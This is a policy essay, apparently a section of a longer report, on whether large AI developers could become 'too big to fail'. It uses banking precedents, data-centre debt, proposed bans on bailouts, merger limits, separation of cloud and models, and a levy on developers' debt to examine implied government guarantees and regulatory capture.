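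The worldwide evidence is less encouraging. The FSB's 2021 finding that moral hazard had fallen relied on market indicators, which suggested that investors found the reforms credible. Banks' funding costs had risen because creditors now thought they might have to bear losses, according to the news report *Too-big-to-fail banks mostly a thing of the past, say regulators*. But the FSB's June 2020 draft had also found that the banks' funding advantage was still about as large as before the crisis, as the New York Fed's economists noted in *Did Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms Work Globally?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2020).

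Both findings can be true, because the advantage could have grown during the crisis, when governments were rescuing banks, and then shrunk back to its 2007 level. That would be a modest success, since the belief in rescues was already harmful in 2007. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, accepts that the comparison with 2007 may hold for all 30 G-SIBs together but says it does not reflect the American experience. The Forum has an obvious interest in saying so, but Berndt and colleagues' results support its claim.

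*Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, a response to the FSB's draft, concludes that too-big-to-fail "is still with us". It also faults the FSB for taking too narrow a view of shareholders' equity. Besides preventing bankruptcy, plenty of equity lets a bank take a loss without having to sell assets in a hurry. Similarly, an AI developer with plenty of equity could survive a bad year without cancelling orders that its suppliers had borrowed against.

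The American banks are on a public list of systemically important firms, yet creditors expect a rescue less than they did before the list existed. Designating a firm therefore does not have to create a promise of rescue. The list came with requirements for extra capital, loss-absorbing debt and resolution plans, and a before-and-after comparison cannot show which of these changed creditors' expectations, or whether Lehman's bankruptcy did.

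The data also stop just before 12 March 2023, when American regulators guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank, which was not on the list and had closed two days earlier. The guarantee included deposits above the insurance limit of $250,000. The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a 2026 report by Matthew Scherer, puts the cost to the deposit insurer at about $20 billion. Scherer thinks the depositors got their money because they were rich and well connected, while the officials involved said they feared for the financial system. On either account, leaving a large developer off a list would do little to convince lenders that the government would not rescue it.

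### Where AI developers get their money

With banks, creditors' beliefs about a rescue matter most, because a rescue usually protects creditors first and may wipe out shareholders. A developer that raises most of its money by selling shares therefore gains less from the expectation of a rescue. But its shareholders would benefit if the government helped before the developer failed, for example by guaranteeing its loans or forgiving its taxes.

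According to Fortune (2026), investors until recently took comfort that the profits of companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet covered much of the cost of the industry's data centres, whereas the American railways of the 19th century had relied on borrowing. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to raise what they needed from the stock market or Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds.

The sums have since grown. *After the AI Crash* (2026), by Asad Ramzanali, reports that five large cloud companies expected to invest about $700 billion in 2026. Developers also depend on partners that promise to build capacity for them, and some of those partners invest in the developers they sell to.

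The banking mechanism fits data-centre debt best. Suppose a construction company borrows $50 billion to build data centres and leases them all to one developer. The lenders' main worry is that the developer will stop paying rent. If they think the government would rescue the developer, they might reduce the premium they charge from 3% to 1.5%, saving the construction company $750 million a year. The company can pass some of that on as lower rent, so the developer gets cheaper computing without borrowing itself.

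A supervisor would struggle to see this happening. According to the AI Now Institute, technology companies often borrow for data centres through separate legal entities, so the debt does not appear in their own accounts. The institute wants the government to ban this practice for public companies, or at least investigate the deals fully. Berndt and colleagues could study banks because large banks publish detailed accounts and investors trade contracts on their debt. For private AI companies, a supervisor would first have to collect the leases, guarantees and purchase commitments that tie each developer to other firms' debts.

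Some evidence suggests that lenders do not yet count on a government rescue. *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming 'too big to fail'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the cost of insuring against a default by the chipmaker Nvidia rose to record levels after it announced $750 billion of AI deals. Lenders who were certain of a rescue would have had little reason to pay more for that insurance. Nvidia is not an AI developer, though, and its customers might seem more likely to receive government help.

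### Rescues of companies that are not banks

Scherer argues that an AI company's failure would not be dangerous in the ways a bank's failure is. No technology company holds the money people use to pay their bills, lends to small businesses, or keeps billions of dollars of its rivals' cash. A developer's investors could also wait for ordinary bankruptcy, which is too slow for a bank's depositors.

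This is a good reason to think a government would not *need* to rescue a developer's investors. It is weaker evidence that a government would refuse, because Scherer's own history includes several rescues of companies with no depositors. Congress helped the defence contractor Lockheed in 1971 because it seemed essential to national security, and it helped the airlines after the attacks of September 2001. General Motors and Chrysler received about $80 billion in all, and government loans got both through bankruptcy within weeks.

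An AI developer would struggle to justify a rescue by the jobs it would save. Scherer points out that OpenAI employed roughly 4,000 people, and that Nvidia and Alphabet together had fewer employees than General Motors had in 2008. National security is a much better argument. Scherer's reason for rejecting it, that generative AI is too unreliable for serious military or intelligence work, is out of date. Anthropic announced in late November 2026 that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards, although the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. Lenders know that a government might be very reluctant to let a bankruptcy court auction such models.

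A plan like the one for Hazel, the invented developer, could protect the models without protecting the lenders. The shareholders would lose everything and the creditors would share what remained. Lenders will expect this outcome only if someone has arranged it in advance.

### How the question reached Washington

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested a federal "backstop" for investment in AI infrastructure, citing AI's importance to the economy and the need to stay ahead of China. Friar withdrew the remark after a public outcry. OpenAI clarified that it did not want the government to backstop its loans, but said the government had to play its part in expanding the country's industrial capacity for AI.

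The difference between a backstop and a bailout matters less to lenders than it might seem. A backstop guarantees loans before anything goes wrong and a bailout pays afterward, but either way taxpayers bear losses that lenders would otherwise have to price. Earlier in the argument over OpenAI's finances, an investor had asked Altman how a company with $13 billion of revenue could afford $1.4 trillion of commitments. An opinion column in The Blaze concluded, without offering evidence, that Altman must be counting on the government. The column shows how quickly people outside the company had begun to assume a rescue.

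Later that month David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth and that "a reversal would risk recession". Scherer treats Friar's and Sacks's remarks as the start of a campaign for a bailout, but they could also be ordinary lobbying for investment. Whatever the motive, an official who says the country cannot risk a downturn makes government help look more likely to a lender deciding how much interest to charge.

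In August 2026 Jeff Schmid, the president of the Kansas City Fed, asked whether AI was becoming another sector that was too big to fail. He said it had grown enough that policymakers should start discussing it as a matter for the whole economy and compare the spending with earlier booms. He did not propose any help for the sector. Stanciuc puts the large technology companies' AI spending commitments at nearly $2.4 trillion, and reports a warning from the Bank for International Settlements that an AI bust could hit credit markets as hard as the 2008 crisis did.

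Democrats in Congress then tried to rule out a rescue. In late October 2026, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters introduced a House resolution opposing a bailout, with 11 co-sponsors, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026). On 19 November, Senator Adam Schiff of California wrote that "no AI company is too big to fail" and that Congress must make clear that taxpayers would not fund a bailout (Schiff, 2026). He planned a Senate resolution, according to Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026), which cited a report that Democrats thought a message about the industry's precarious finances would appeal to voters.

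### How a bust could enlarge the survivors

AI companies can grow larger even if a government spends no money rescuing them. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a bust like those of the railway age could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

The financial crisis is a worrying precedent. Between March 2008 and January 2009, JPMorgan Chase took over Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, Bank of America bought Merrill Lynch, and Wells Fargo merged with Wachovia. Officials encouraged these deals and helped negotiate some. In the Bear Stearns deal, the New York Fed agreed to absorb $30 billion of losses, while JPMorgan took on $1.4 billion. The country's four largest banks now together hold more than $9 trillion of assets, and the smallest of the four is nearly three times as large as the fifth-largest bank.

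Scherer expects an AI bust to hurt Oracle and newer AI-focused cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, first. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have income from other businesses and could buy these companies cheaply. According to the AI Now Institute, the largest technology companies have enough money to absorb short-term losses and still end up best placed for long-term gains. Each purchase would make the buyer harder to replace, and so a more plausible candidate for rescue in the next crisis.

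### Rules that only giants can afford

Critics worry that supervision could protect the largest developers in another way. In response to Anthropic's proposals, Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, says that audits and risk assessments are fixed costs that big laboratories can absorb and small companies cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). He adds that such rules would not work at all for the many small, customised models that businesses are adopting.

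The usual reply to Sacks is that tiered supervision spares small companies, as the FRONTIER Act largely would. This answers the objection for small companies.

This argument is less convincing for a company that has just reached the top tier. If a verifier and the staff to deal with it cost $50 million a year, that is 1.5% of annual AI spending for a developer that spends $3.3 billion, but about 0.1% for one that spends $40 billion. The companies that might one day challenge the leaders would therefore bear the heaviest burden relative to their size. Congress could reduce that burden by charging verification fees in proportion to spending.

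Exemptions also leave large developers' borrowing advantage in place. A small developer outside the tiers avoids the cost of an audit, but it still competes with a large one that can borrow more cheaply because lenders expect the government to rescue it. In the earlier example, that expectation was worth $1.5 billion a year, 30 times the assumed cost of the verifier. A regime that exempts small developers without removing this implied guarantee could still entrench the large ones.

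Every exemption that protects competition also reduces safety, because it leaves some capable models with less scrutiny. Advocates of stricter rules reply to Sacks that small models are risky too, especially those that anyone can download and alter.

### When developers help to write the rules

Capture means a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Large developers have the staff, data and access to shape a law in detail, which is reason enough to be suspicious of their proposals.

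On 30 November 2026 the leading laboratories all called for limits within hours of one another. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the laboratories, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next. He also suggested letting the government block training runs or releases. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's plan for shared limits on capability. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister for a global agreement that humans must always control AI. That week Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman said there was "no path forward without regulation".

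They may mean it. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. Amodei confirmed part of this, and said Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. That delay costs money, and the proposed pause could cost more, since the best open-weight model of late 2026 was only about 64 to 93 days behind. If the pause bound the leading American companies but not Moonshot, those companies might lose much of their lead.

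The other reading is that the companies expect regulation and want to choose it. A pause that binds everyone stops a rival from overtaking the leader. The laboratories had made similar appeals in September and then signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Eleven weeks after the first appeal, there was still no new law. *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*, an article on Law Commentary, which also published Luckey (2026), reports that Anthropic privately offered lawmakers its own bill, which would restrict when the government can block a dangerous model. This need not contradict Amodei's public position, since any law that grants a power has to set conditions for using it. But the power is only as useful as those conditions allow, and in this case a company subject to the power proposed them.

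A company can have both motives, so trying to decide which is the real one is of limited use. A legislator can take the warnings seriously as evidence from people who have seen the models, but still have someone else write the thresholds, exceptions and deadlines. Publishing every draft that a developer submits would help, as would making officials wait a year or two before they take a job with a company they supervised.

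Some lobbying is against rules. GARP (2025), a professional association for risk managers, described large technology companies using their influence mainly to remove obstacles, with some success. The biggest exemptions from American tariffs, for example, covered $34 billion a month of imported computer parts. Scherer likewise writes that Congress weakened the post-crisis banking reforms before they passed, and that enforcement proved vulnerable to industry pressure. If AI regulation follows the same course, a strict law could become lenient once the public stops paying attention.

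Capture can also make a rescue more likely. An official who has spent three years approving a developer's safety plans will look foolish if the developer collapses, and may argue for saving it. The safety supervisor should therefore have no money to lend and no vote on any financial help. The name given to these developers also matters a little. Mehta proposes "Systemically Important AI Institution", which copies a banking term that investors associate with bailouts. "Very large frontier developer" avoids that association.

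### Whether anyone would believe a ban

The House resolution is the most detailed attempt so far to rule out a rescue. The text by Casar (2026) opposes special help for insolvent AI companies, and for financial firms that get into trouble through AI, in several forms:

- emergency loans from the Federal Reserve under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act
- money from the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which the Treasury controls
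- direct investments of capital
- guarantees of debt

Insolvent AI companies would go through ordinary bankruptcy, in a way that protected workers and pension savers without concentrating the market further. Help would go to the people harmed by the downturn.

Luckey explains that the resolution would not change any law. It will also lapse in January 2027 unless its sponsors introduce it again. They may well do so, because Democrats will then control the House and Waters is in line to chair the committee that oversees the Federal Reserve.

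People would doubt a binding ban on rescues, just as Bernanke expected them to doubt any promise not to rescue. Manríquez (2026) points out in *‘Let Them Fail’* that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 already forbids the Federal Reserve to use section 13(3) to save a single failing firm. But in 2020 the Federal Reserve could still set up very broad lending programmes under the same section. Congress can also repeal its own ban. In 2008 it authorised hundreds of billions of dollars for the banks within weeks of Lehman's failure.

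A ban on rescues can be worth having even if lenders only partly believe it. In the invented example, a ban that cut the perceived chance of rescue from 75% to 40% would raise the developer's premium from 0.5% to 1.2%, an extra $700 million a year. The ban would have this effect mainly because it takes the decision away from the few officials who can now act without a vote. Lenders would have to count on Congress publicly passing a new law to help an industry that many voters dislike.

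Casar's text opposes help for "the deployment or sustainment" of an insolvent company's operations, which could rule out paying a bankrupt developer to keep a hospital's service running. The law should let the government buy a vital service for a limited time, provided that none of the money reaches the existing shareholders or lenders. It should also prohibit disguised rescues, since Scherer expects the industry to describe help as an investment. The economist Sumit Sharma argues that a government stake in the leading AI companies would weaken the discipline that markets impose on risk-takers. Such a stake would also give the government a financial reason to save the companies.

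### Limits on mergers

A ban on public money makes a takeover by a stronger rival more tempting, because the deal costs taxpayers nothing up front. Scherer would not let the largest technology companies buy OpenAI, Anthropic or the newer cloud companies in a fire sale. Baer and Wheeler (2026) argue in *Too little, too late* that antitrust enforcement after the fact cannot keep pace with technology markets. It would be even less able to keep up with a bankruptcy in which the buyer takes over the staff and chips within days.

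An absolute ban on such mergers could backfire, since the only bidder able to guard a dangerous model might be one of the largest firms. A workable rule would set a limit in advance, for example that no buyer may end up with more than 40% of the sector's research compute. If no smaller bidder met the security requirements, one of the largest firms could buy the customer contracts while a custodian took the model's weights. The supervisor could lift the limit only if it published its reasons. Bidders would then know the rule before a crisis, and officials would find it harder to waive during one.

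### Separating the cloud from the models

Scherer would also separate the ownership of cloud services and AI, and run the cloud as a public utility, like electricity. Many organisations that never use AI rely on the same few cloud companies, so if one of those companies lost heavily on AI, unrelated services could be endangered. If the businesses were separate, the government could let the AI company fail without worrying about other organisations' websites and payrolls.

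Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* that whoever controls the infrastructure can decide which companies get to build applications on it.

An AI developer separated from its parent company would fail more often, because the profits of a parent such as Alphabet can carry an AI business through several bad years, but each failure would do less damage elsewhere. For financial failures, that trade-off is acceptable if customers can switch to another provider. Separation could also make safety failures more likely, because a company close to bankruptcy has a strong incentive to release a model early. A milder version would leave ownership unchanged but require the cloud business to have its own accounts, capital and staff, and forbid it to guarantee the AI business's debts.

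### Public alternatives

A rescue is hardest to refuse when a failed company's customers have no substitute. A government could maintain a substitute for the few uses that cannot stop, with an open-weight model, enough chips to run it, and staff who test it on real work. The service would not have to match the most advanced models. In the earlier example, serving Hazel's critical customers cost $1.5 million a day, or about $550 million a year. Keeping the equipment ready would cost money even when nobody used it, but far less than Congress provided to the car makers.

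A permanent public service could become a subsidy for customers who never made their own arrangements. To reduce this risk, the government could charge them a yearly fee for access and require them to show that they have tried at least one private substitute.

### Making growth cost something

The banking rules try to cancel the advantage of size by making it expensive to be large. A bank that moves up a bucket has to raise more of its money from shareholders, and GE Capital shrank to escape its designation. The duties proposed for AI developers would cost far too little to have that effect. No developer would give up a $1.5 billion saving on interest to avoid an $8 million supervision fee.

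A levy could come closer. Suppose each developer paid 0.5% a year on debts and purchase commitments between $100 billion and $300 billion, and 1% on anything above that. A developer with $400 billion would owe:

(0.5% × $200bn) + (1% × $100bn) = $2 billion a year

The levy would have to cover data-centre debt that depends on the developer's rent, or companies would avoid it by moving their borrowing into separate entities. Money from shareholders would be exempt, which would encourage developers to rely on funds that can absorb losses. Nobody can yet estimate an AI developer's funding advantage, so the first levy rates would be guesses. A supervisor should compare them with what lenders charge large and small developers.

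The proceeds should go to the Treasury or pay for the public fallback. If they went into a fund for failing developers, lenders would take the fund as a sign that a rescue was coming.
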